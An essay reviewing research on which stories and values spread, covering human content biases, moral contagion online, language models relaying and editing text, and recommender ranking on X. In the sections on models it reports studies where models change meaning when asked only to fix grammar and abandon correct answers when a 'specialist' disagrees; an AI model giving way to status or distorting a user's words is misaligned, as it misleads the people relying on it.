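Counterintuitive content breaks a basic expectation about the kind of thing it describes. A ghost that walks through a wall is counterintuitive, while a man who owns ninety umbrellas is only bizarre. Justin Barrett and Melanie Nyhof found in 2001 that people passed on descriptions with a few such violations more faithfully than ordinary or bizarre ones. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) reports that studies have found the memory advantage in France, Nepal, Gabon and the United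 States. However, some experiments find it only when the impossible element helps make the story coherent, which may be why Bartlett's readers dropped the supernatural events they couldn't follow. Counterintuitive content is common in traditional folk tales but fairly rare in urban legends and fake news.

### Remembering a story and choosing to share it

Most of these experiments tested memory, but someone who shares a post online doesn't have to remember it. Stubbersfield's review therefore separates choosing to read something, remembering it, and choosing to pass it on. The evidence for threat and negativity biases is fairly consistent for attention and memory but much more mixed for passing things on. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn asked 30 other people which legends they wanted to read or pass on and found no significant difference between the types, though a study that small could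 easily miss one.

Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared retelling and sharing directly, using three stories. Each had a neutral version and a version with one detail changed to make it negative, threatening or disgusting. In the story about a hospital outbreak, for example, the disease spread either by touch or through contaminated faeces. 1,080 people retold the stories in chains of three, and 1,200 others said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large site such as Reddit or with friends. The table converts the statistically significant sharing results into odds relative to the neutral version.

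| Detail added | Retelling from memory | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Survived better | 1.9 times the odds | 1.8 times the odds |
| Threatening | Survived better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | 0.7 times the odds | No clear difference |

Participants said they would share the stories 27% of the time anonymously and 18% of the time with friends. Acerbi suggests, against the usual assumption, that content may bias online sharing less than oral storytelling, because people can share a story online without having to remember it. The suggestion is tentative because the study used only one story for each kind of content, nobody actually posted anything, and even the neutral outbreak story was about catching a disease.

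### Does the storyteller matter more than the story?

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out the main theory of prestige bias in 2001. They distinguished prestige, which people grant freely, from dominance, which rests on force or threats. In their account, learners offer skilled people respect and favours in return for the chance to watch them and ask questions. Newcomers can then copy whoever receives this respect, without having to judge anyone's skill themselves.

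Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested prestige and content together in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*. A professional author wrote two creation stories of about 850 words each, with the kinds of content found in real creation stories. The 163 British and American participants heard one story in Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England, and the other in a lower-prestige accent, from the West Country for the British participants and the inland South for the Americans. After a five-minute memory game to distract them, they retold each story aloud, recalling 14% of its propositions on average.

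Content mattered much more than prestige. The high-prestige accent multiplied the odds of recalling a proposition by 1.16. Information relevant to survival multiplied them by 1.86, social and negative emotional information by more, and violations of basic biology, such as a child growing out of a rock, by 7.56. So if a listener had a 14% chance of recalling some detail, the prestigious accent would raise it to about 16%, relevance to survival to about 23%, and a violation of basic biology to about 55%. The estimate for biological violations is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the multiplier of 3.9 to 14.6.

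The accent improved recall mainly for plain details without these attractions and for everyday social information. Berl and colleagues suggest that people rely on prestige when the content gives them no other reason to pay attention. Prestige, content and the participants' characteristics together explained only about 11% of the variation in recall. Differences between individual listeners and between sentences explained far more.

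Berl and colleagues review other experiments that had similar results. In 2018, Alberto Acerbi and Jamshid Tehrani found that a famous author's name had little effect on which quotations people preferred, compared with the content of the quotations. In another study, learning that a work belonged to a prominent museum's collection affected art professionals' appreciation of it, but not other people's.

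Still, this experiment made it hard for prestige to show an effect. The theory is largely about whom people choose to listen to, but these participants had to listen to both speakers. An accent is also a weak sign of skill, and a West Country voice might well be more convincing about cows than a BBC one. Outside the laboratory, prestigious people have bigger audiences, so a celebrity can spread a value widely even if their followers are no easier to persuade than anyone else's.

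### Moral language online

The online evidence closest to values concerns moral-emotional words, such as "fight" and "war" (Hendrix, 2021, *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*). Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, found that people shared political tweets about 20% more for each additional word of this kind, an effect they called moral contagion. Negative language spread more in tweets about climate change, and positive language spread more in tweets about same-sex marriage.

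In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) doubted the finding because large, noisy datasets can make almost anything look like a cause. To show this, they built a deliberately absurd model, "XYZ contagion", in which the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet predicts how often people share it. The moral contagion model performed no better than XYZ contagion.

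Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, then ran a large preregistered replication and pooled the available studies. The replication found 15% more sharing for each moral-emotional word, and the pooled estimate was 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). At 12% per word, a message with three such words would get about 40% more shares than one with none, compared with 73% more on the original estimate. The result also held when the researchers used a language model, GPT-3.5, to measure moral-emotional content.

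The correlation is probably real, though smaller than it first appeared. Its cause is less clear. On days with big political news, people may both use words like "fight" more and share more of everything. Pooling more correlational studies can't rule that out, so Burton and colleagues' warning still applies.

The language that gets engagement also varies by setting. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, notes that models of what gets engagement online often explain only 10% to 20% of the variation, and some explain much less. Archaeologists on X responded more to good news and professional achievements than to confrontation. New York Times readers were more likely to email one another uplifting, exciting stories. Studying only political posts on X would therefore exaggerate how much people like outrage.

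### Does sharing a value mean holding it?

Even if moral words do cause sharing, the people who share or see a message may not adopt its values. Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to persuade than most writers on propaganda assume, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Acerbi, drawing on Mercier's work, says that propaganda seldom changes people's minds, and that a convincing argument from someone they trust is more likely to. If they are right, content biases affect what people see and talk about more than what they come to value.

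Acerbi argues that people share things to look competent or funny, show which side they are on, express who they are, or join in with what everyone else is doing, and that passing on information is often a by-product. Jonathan Bright's 2016 study of the BBC website fits this well. The site's most-read category was accidents and disasters, but its most-shared categories were social welfare, and science and technology. Across categories, there was no positive correlation between reading and sharing.

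The number of times a message is copied can be a poor measure of how many people adopt its values. Between 2009 and 2011, a message circulated on Facebook saying that nobody should die or go broke because they couldn't pay for health care. It asked readers to post it as their status for the rest of the day if they agreed. More than 470,000 exact copies appeared, but the message may have converted hardly anyone, because it invited only people who already agreed. Other users rewrote it to attack government taxes, or to demand that nobody go without a beer.

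The audience also affects what people pass on. Stubbersfield's review describes an experiment in which people favoured negative content when the receiver was absent but not when the receiver was present. In another, people preferred to tell positive stories to strangers and negative ones to friends. Their beliefs presumably didn't change with the audience, so their choices must partly reflect how they wanted to be seen.

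This objection is largely correct about the people who share, so counts of shares or retweets can't measure adoption. But it gives weaker support to the idea that sharing has no effect on values, because a person who posts a slogan just to fit in still shows it to others, and some of them may take it seriously.

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) found in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* that people believe information about hazards more readily than information about benefits. Later work found this tendency stronger among those who think the world is dangerous. Because the bias affects belief, it can't be explained as showing off. It also makes some sense, since ignoring a real danger usually does more harm than worrying about a false one.

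Insincere sharing could also change people's values by changing what they think others value. Carriere's *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* describes experiments by William Brady and colleagues in which some participants saw news feeds that made other people seem angrier than they were. These participants thought their social network was more outraged and judged expressions of outrage to be more socially appropriate. Someone with a conformist bias might then become sincerely outraged, although people can come to see outrage as more acceptable without changing their own values.

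A proper test would measure sharing and belief in the same people. Bright compared categories of article, and Acerbi's experiment asked whether people would share a story but not whether they believed it. Researchers could ask people what they value, show them posts that express a competing value, record what they share, and ask about their values again some months later. Without such a study, we can't say how many shares it takes to convert one person, or whether that number is similar for kind and cruel values.

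### From stories to values

Participants in Berl and colleagues' experiment recalled only 6.6% of the moral propositions, the lowest share for any kind of content, though this disadvantage disappeared once the analysis took other factors into account. This is consistent with the Twitter results, since people can share a tweet without remembering it, and moral language is a good way to show which side they are on. But it suggests that a bare rule, such as "share your food", is not especially memorable. The rule might last longer in a story about a greedy brother who refused to share and starved.

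If so, content biases may have more influence on how people express a value than on which values spread most. Campaigners for and against immigration can both tell a frightening story about a particular family, so a bias towards such stories would favour one side only if its values were easier to convey that way. That may be true of some values. It is easier to tell a gripping story about loyalty or vigilance, which readily suggest a villain, than about patience. None of these experiments measured whether such values spread further as a result.

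They didn't measure benefit either. A preference for threatening content could help people who live among real dangers and harm people who live in safety but read about murders all day. The same preference would produce a positive covariance between spread and benefit in one place and a negative one in another. It is therefore risky to assume that a bias that served people well in conversation will also serve them well in other media, including text from language models. Stubbersfield and Acerbi report in *Human-like content biases in Large Language Models* that these models show many of the same content biases as people when they retell stories.

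## What do language models keep and drop when they pass text on?

The early evidence that language models share people's content biases comes from an old model, the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave it stories from five earlier experiments on people and asked it to shorten each one, then gave it its own summary with the same request. They ran five chains of three steps for each experiment.

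The model favoured the same kinds of content as people in the original study. It kept about 6 percentage points more of the details that fitted gender stereotypes than of those that didn't, 12 points more of the negative events than the positive ones, and 32 points more of the social information than the rest. The gap was largest for threats, at 52 points. For example, the model tended to keep warnings that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles and drop remarks that the shoe might smell. It also kept biologically counterintuitive details well and mostly interpreted ambiguous events negatively. Unlike the people in that study, it kept a student's affair with her professor better than ordinary social information.

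A model has no body to injure, so these biases need a different explanation from the human ones. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that people have long preferred to write down and repeat gossip, bad news and information about threats, which makes such content common in the text that models learn from. If so, the model's biases result from earlier cultural selection. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected later models to keep most of these biases, because developers would see little harm in them apart from the gender stereotypes.

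### Where repeated rewriting leads

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains, of 50 steps, with six models. They started from 20 texts by human writers and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They were looking for attractors, which are states towards which texts converge from different starting points. To find them, they fitted a straight line to the first and last scores of many chains:

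final = I + s × initial

Here *s* is the share of an initial difference between texts that remains at the end of a chain, and *I* is the line's intercept. The attractor's position is I/(1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s. If *I* were 0.4 and *s* were 0.2, for example, a text that starts at 0 would end at 0.4 and one that starts at 1 would end at 0.6. A second chain would bring them to 0.48 and 0.52, and further chains would bring both closer to 0.5.

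Toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost zero. Attraction was weakest when the models had to preserve the text's meaning and strongest when they were free to continue it. The freer tasks also made texts more positive. Perez and colleagues compared two models with versions that lacked the final training to follow instructions, and found that this training seemed to strengthen the pull away from toxicity. Developers can therefore change what a model keeps, whatever was in its original training data.

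The result after one step sometimes didn't predict the result of the whole chain. In one task, a Mistral model's text was less toxic than a small Llama model's after the first step, but after nine steps the Llama model's text was much less toxic. However, *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly refines its own text, the changes soon become small and superficial.

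### A hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used chains of 100 steps to test what happens to facts, doubt, disagreement and emotion. At each step, a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous copy's message and an instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". They ran 100 chains for each condition and ended each chain by asking the model to share the message with a human reader.

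One text was an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with 26 facts to track. An average of 8.8 survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The article also shrank from 195 words to about 50, so it ended up with slightly more facts per word. The city's name always survived, but half of the percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" disappeared within one to three steps. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines a related problem, in which a summary turns a past result about one sample into a general claim.

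Text that lost its hedges could end up sounding more or less confident, depending on how it started. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from one that called everything speculative to one that called doubt "pure delusion". The versions' confidence scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 out of 10 at the start and converged to about 4.4. The chain corrected some overclaiming, but it also removed a clue to how strong the evidence was, since a careful scientist and a crank would end up sounding about equally confident.

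The models preserved disagreement less well. One text presented three perspectives on data privacy and said that every approach had drawbacks. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 perspectives remained, and only 59% of the resulting texts still acknowledged a trade-off. The texts increasingly described a framework with several parts instead of people who disagreed, though they seldom argued for one side. The count of perspectives may exaggerate the loss because it included a perspective only if at least two of its keywords remained, so it could miss a paraphrase.

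Two further texts tested which arguments survive. One discussed allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes, and the other discussed hosting a controversial speaker at a university. Each gave a strong and a weak argument for each side, where "strong" means that the argument comes to mind easily and persuades people. For housing, affordability was a strong argument and lower carbon emissions a weak one. The final texts kept 25% of the key phrases from the strong arguments and 14% of those from the weak ones. Political direction made little difference, with 19% surviving from arguments in favour and 20% from arguments against.

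Weak arguments survived about as well as strong ones when each was passed down a chain alone, and lost out mainly when they shared a text. If we treat the argument as the cultural variant, this is selection for persuasive arguments. Ghafouri and Ferrara call this a quality filter, but a persuasive argument need not be sound, and a weak one may matter a great deal to a few people. Position may also explain part of the gap, since the strong arguments came first and third in both texts and the weak ones second and fourth. Two issues are too few to rule out a political slant on others.

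### What happens to strong feelings

To study emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara used social media posts about leaving a job and moving to a new city. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, the most intense post, full of capital letters and crying, fell from 6.75 to 3.65, while a moderately excited post fell only from 4.02 to 3.17. In a second experiment, each post expressed a particular emotion, and a language model judged which of five emotions best described the result.

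| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Most of the posts that expressed disgust had become hopeful after 100 steps. The method may explain part of this change, because the judge had no neutral option and might well label a bland post about a new job hopeful. But a separate rating of hope in these posts also rose, from 1.36 to 2.95 out of 5.

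Anxiety lasted through 100 relays but mostly disappeared when a model rewrote the posts once for people, leaving the average anxious post with a positive tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that models trained to be helpful equate being helpful with being positive. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it shows that the intended audience can matter more than the number of relays.

### How people judged the results

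For each kind of text, about 200 people read either the originals or versions that had gone through the whole chain and the final rewriting. The ratings below are out of 7, except in the first row.

| Measure | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the library article | 81% | 42% |
| Hesitant sweetener text is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Overconfident sweetener text is credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
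| Would share the hesitant sweetener text | 3.19 | 4.20 |
| Privacy text presents perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Campus speaker text presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Support for hosting the speaker | 4.84 | 4.71 (no clear difference) |
| Low-intensity personal post feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| High-intensity personal post feels genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |

After the chain, 78% of readers could still give the cost of the library project, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against it. Readers noticed some of what was missing and rated the shortened article as less informative. The sweetener texts' gain in credibility is less surprising given that the researchers had written the originals to sound too hesitant or too certain. The study did not compare the models with human editors, who would also have lost many facts when cutting an article to 50 words.

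Readers' support for the library project and the campus speaker hardly changed, although they became less confident in their views on the speaker and gave safety more weight. People were more willing to share the sweetener texts after they had passed through the chain, but no more willing to use sweeteners. So the chain could increase a text's reach without increasing adoption, at least after one short reading.

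### When models edit people's writing

Many people ask a language model to edit their writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models often changed the meaning, even when asked only for grammatical corrections. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason.

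In a separate experiment, people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those without access to one. The researchers assigned access at random, but people chose how much to rely on the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

The edits to the car essays also increased emotional language. Positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students' own revisions changed most emotional categories by less than 5%. The prose also became more formal and analytical, with fewer pronouns. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training on human ratings rewards whatever convinces most readers, and they wonder whether the result is a written equivalent of clickbait.

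The increase in emotional words is compatible with the muting that Ghafouri and Ferrara found, because the two studies measured different things. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a list, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara had a model rate the intensity of a whole text. GPT-5 mini's revision of one essay, for example, mentions a fatal collision and the promise of fewer crashes in a calm tone. The tasks also differed, since passing on the important parts of a message encourages cutting, while improving an argument encourages adding things that might persuade. Even the flattest career post became flatter in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, so the two kinds of task do not appear to pull texts towards the same moderate level of emotion.

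The direction of change also depends on the model and the language. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve arguments, including essays from the same student collection. The English texts became more negative in tone, while a set of short German ones became more positive. Some emotions are easier to remove than others. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system for toning down news that cut measured anger by about 29% but barely changed fear. Replacing a word like "outrage" makes a report less angry, but a report about a war remains frightening because of the events it describes.

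### Do models defer to authority?

Models also respond to a claim's apparent source. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and two other early models false claims, such as that water is highly toxic. The models answered wrongly more often when the claim was written like a research paper than when it was written like a tweet. But a paper may also seem to offer more evidence than a tweet, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the source's status.

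In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested whether models change their answers more often when the assistant disagreeing with them is called a specialist. They asked models yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, supplied the evidence, and then told them that another assistant disagreed. GPT-4o mini changed 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist. In a stricter test, the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave exactly the same argument. The specialist label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three older models, and by 2.0 points overall in four newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

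Changing an answer is helpful if the first one was wrong. If a share *a* of the first answers is correct, and the model changes wrong answers at rate *b* and correct ones at rate *h*, then accuracy rises only when

b/h > a/(1 − a)

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, then changes 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, so it gains 2 correct answers and loses 9. To become more accurate, it would need to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. Of the models that Tang and Lin tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough. But the specialist label wasn't always harmful. It made Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly more accurate than anonymous disagreement did.

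A persuader's status may influence larger models less. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), giving the persuader higher status raised the success rate from 25.0% to 30.9% with a small Qwen model, but had less effect with larger ones such as GPT-5. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that researchers can steer models away from this bias toward higher status.

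When models choose between sources, though, larger ones can have stronger preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of articles that said the same thing but named different outlets or journals. Several models consistently favoured particular sources, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with one another. When the models chose between real news stories, the source often mattered more than the content, and telling them to ignore the source had little effect. Some of these preferences are sensible, such as favouring a medical journal for medicine but not for computer vision. Others are harder to defend, since some models preferred sources with more followers and others preferred sources with fewer. If popular assistants favour the same outlets, those outlets' values will reach more people, even if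 readers trust those outlets no more than before.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

Early ChatGPT kept threats and bad news, while Gemini 3.0 Flash toned down strong feelings and made anxious posts cheerful. The models and their training differ, and Perez and colleagues' comparison shows that training can change what a model keeps. But the instructions also differed, because ChatGPT had to shorten a story, while Gemini had to relay what was important and then address a human reader. Bian and colleagues found that early ChatGPT was more likely to share positive posts, so even in 2023 it may have favoured bad news in one task and good news in another.

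The experiments also measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details survived within a story, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's emotion tests rated the mood of a whole post. A model can keep the warning about sprained ankles while removing the alarm. The 2026 results show signs of this. Physical safety was among the best-preserved arguments about the campus speaker, and readers gave safety more weight after the chain. The preference for threats may therefore have persisted in newer models, as Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected, but with a calmer tone.

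None of these studies gave the 2023 stories to current models under both instructions, which would be a direct test. Ghafouri and Ferrara used one relay instruction and one model family, and Google has since released newer versions of those models. Their chains also contained no people until the end. In ordinary life, a person might restore the anger that a model removed, or share only the angriest of ten summaries.

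### Outrage, dissent and doubt

Language models therefore filter text with biases that overlap with people's but aren't the same. Some of these biases could reduce the advantage of values that merely spread well. If people share moral outrage partly because of its wording, a model that rewrites an insult as a mild complaint makes them less likely to share it. That would benefit readers whom the outrage only made miserable.

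The same filter can remove things that people need. For example, a nurse might write a long post about resigning in disgust at dangerous staffing levels. After several models have summarised it in turn, the post may describe only a nurse looking forward to the next stage of their career. Doubt and minority objections may also be lost, because they take up space and rarely look important. Without them, a society may find it harder to notice that a popular value is harming people.

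None of these experiments measured whether the surviving values were better for anyone, so they don't show whether values that spread more tend to be more or less beneficial. They do suggest that the effect, good or bad, doesn't require long chains. In the 2023 experiments, most of the change came in the first summary, and in 2026 a single rewrite for human readers removed most of the anxiety that 100 relays had preserved.

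## Do recommender systems favour values their users would not choose?

A recommender determines how many people see a post without changing its content, whereas a language model changes the content when it summarises the post. Platforms want people to keep scrolling, but a computer can't rank posts by that aim directly, so platforms have it predict whether a particular user will react to a particular post. People react to many things they wish they hadn't seen, so a recommender could spread values that its users wouldn't choose.

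### How a post gets its place in the feed

On Twitter, now X, about 42 million daily users write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred of them, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The recommender removes clearly illegal material, collects candidate posts, and then ranks them for each user.

In engagement-based ranking, a model predicts the chance that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking the post or replying to it. The platform gives each action a weight and adds up the results:

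score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here *p* is the predicted chance of an action and *w* is its weight. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

Twitter published the weights in its recommendation algorithm in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a repost counted for as much as two likes, and a reply that the post's author answered for as much as 150. It reports that a plain reply counted for as much as 27 reposts, or 54 likes. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites the same file but gives a maximum of 27 likes, half as much. The invented example below uses the lower figure.

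Suppose the feed is ranking two posts for a nurse named Ana. In one, a friend describes looking after her own father, and Ana would be glad to have read it. In the other, a stranger claims that nurses are lazy. Ana may well reply to that post, but she will wish she hadn't seen it.

| Invented post | Chance of a like (weight 1) | Chance of a repost (weight 2) | Chance of a reply (weight 27) | Score |
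|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's account | 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.44 |
| Stranger's insult | 2% | 1% | 5% | 1.39 |

Ana is ten times as likely to like her friend's post, but the insult scores three times as high. The insult would rank first whenever a reply counted for more than about six likes. A platform can also give unwelcome actions a negative weight. If there were a 1% chance that Ana would block the stranger, a block would have to cancel about 96 likes to bring the insult down to the score of her friend's post. If Ana does reply, the system has more evidence that she responds to posts like this.

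X still ranks posts this way, but in the code it published in January 2026, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicts the user's actions. xAI's *X algorithm* says this network is adapted from Grok-1, one of the company's language models, and replaces every feature that engineers had designed by hand. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reports that the scoring favours posts the user will probably like and penalises those that may lead to a block. In May xAI added new sources of candidate posts but kept the weighted sum.

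The system that now ranks X's feed uses a language model's architecture, but it doesn't necessarily judge what posts say. According to CGTN, it scores them from the user's past interactions. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, it is doubtful whether the released code makes clear what role Grok plays. The recommender doesn't write posts, but AI-generated posts can gain reach as human ones do, by getting reactions.

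### What people learn to post

Ranking also affects what people write. Platforms show authors almost immediately how many views, likes and shares their posts get, and Acerbi cites work by Björn Lindström and colleagues showing that people adjust their posting to get more. He expects people who earn money from posting to adapt fastest. They are probably a minority of users but may have a disproportionate share of the audience.

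In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady, Killian McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users and found that people who received likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Two experiments with 240 people supported the finding. People also matched the level of outrage around them. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to likes and shares.

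Those rewards come from other people, so some of this would happen even in an unranked feed. An engagement-based recommender adds to them by showing posts that get early reactions to more people, who can react in turn. The person posting may be no angrier than before and may only have learned which of several sincere opinions gets noticed, but readers still see more of the angry one.

### What ranking adds to people's own choices

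It is hard to tell how much recommender systems contribute to an angry feed. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents got more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but it could not determine how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. Users also shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow. On YouTube, studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier blamed the platform's recommendations.

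Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated the two influences in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked timeline, which a browser extension copied and hid from view, and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, and said for each whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

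The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological posts, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much the chronological posts varied.

| Measure | Ranked posts compared with chronological posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's or another political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
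| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the recommender's picks, which made them a little happier as well as angrier. On politics, though, the recommender satisfied them less than showing the newest posts would have.

When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by what each user said they wanted, anger fell. Hostility fell too, but mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Participants seem to have objected more to attacks on their own side than to attacks in general, so the result doesn't show that they wanted a gentler feed. However, there were only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so participants may have had few civil posts by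 opponents to prefer.

The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Comparing the recommender with a chronological feed probably understates its influence, because earlier recommendations had already affected whom people followed, and people writing tweets had learned which kinds it ranks highly.

Epstein and colleagues examined values more directly by surveying 715 American X users about their values in September and October 2024 and having a language model label the values expressed in their feeds. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and achievement. They then compared how each person ranked the values with how common each value was in posts from accounts the person followed, and with how much the recommender promoted it. They measured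 each match with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the accounts they followed, so they had chosen sources that broadly shared their values. The average correlation with the values that the recommender promoted was −0.15. X gave extra reach to posts about following rules, security and tradition, and less to posts about caring, dependability, concern for all people and protecting nature. It also demoted posts expressing self-enhancement, Schwartz's term for values such as power and achievement, so it did not simply reward selfishness.

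The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, for whom the correlation was −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlations were −0.20 and +0.04. Participants underestimated the mismatch. On average, even Democrats thought the feed promoted values in an order slightly closer to their own than to the reverse.

In this study, people's likes, reposts and choice of accounts to follow agreed fairly well with the values they stated. Their replies agreed much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Ana, for example, reposts what she approves of and replies to what annoys her. Because surveys invite people to describe themselves flatteringly, an economist might say that behaviour reveals what they really value, but here different kinds of behaviour gave different answers. A system that gives replies a heavy weight learns from the kind that least reflects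 what people value.

This is a plausible explanation for the mismatch, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it causally. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, and the study had value labels for only 961 engagements by 149 people, so the evidence about replies probably comes from around 65 engagements.

### Do attitudes change with the feed?

In the largest attempt to find out, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. People used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. Other studies from the same collaboration also found no effect on attitudes, although users saw a lot of content from like-minded sources.

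In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that these experiments only tested switching a recommender off. If the recommender had already changed people's opinions or the accounts they followed, switching it off might not reverse the change. So in the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's involvement. About a quarter of the participants had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could test switching the recommender on as well as off.

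Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. At the end, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Similarly, 41% did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33%. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

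The experiment had no detectable effect on people's wellbeing, which party they supported, or affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one). Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these attitudes, in line with the Meta result. The group that made this switch was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

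The accounts people followed may explain it. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People keep seeing an account's posts until they unfollow it, so a value can keep its wider reach after the feed stops promoting it.

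However, the experiment did not follow anyone through both switches, so it doesn't show that any one person's opinions changed and then stayed changed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but these users may also have differed in personality. It is also unclear whether conservative posts did well because they drew more reactions or because something else in the ranking helped them. Elon Musk's ownership can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before he bought the platform.

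More targeted changes have shifted affective polarization. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed users' feelings towards the other party by using a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down X's feed. In another experiment, people who left Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. The results for feelings towards the other party are thus mixed, and they probably depend on how much hostile material an experiment adds or removes.

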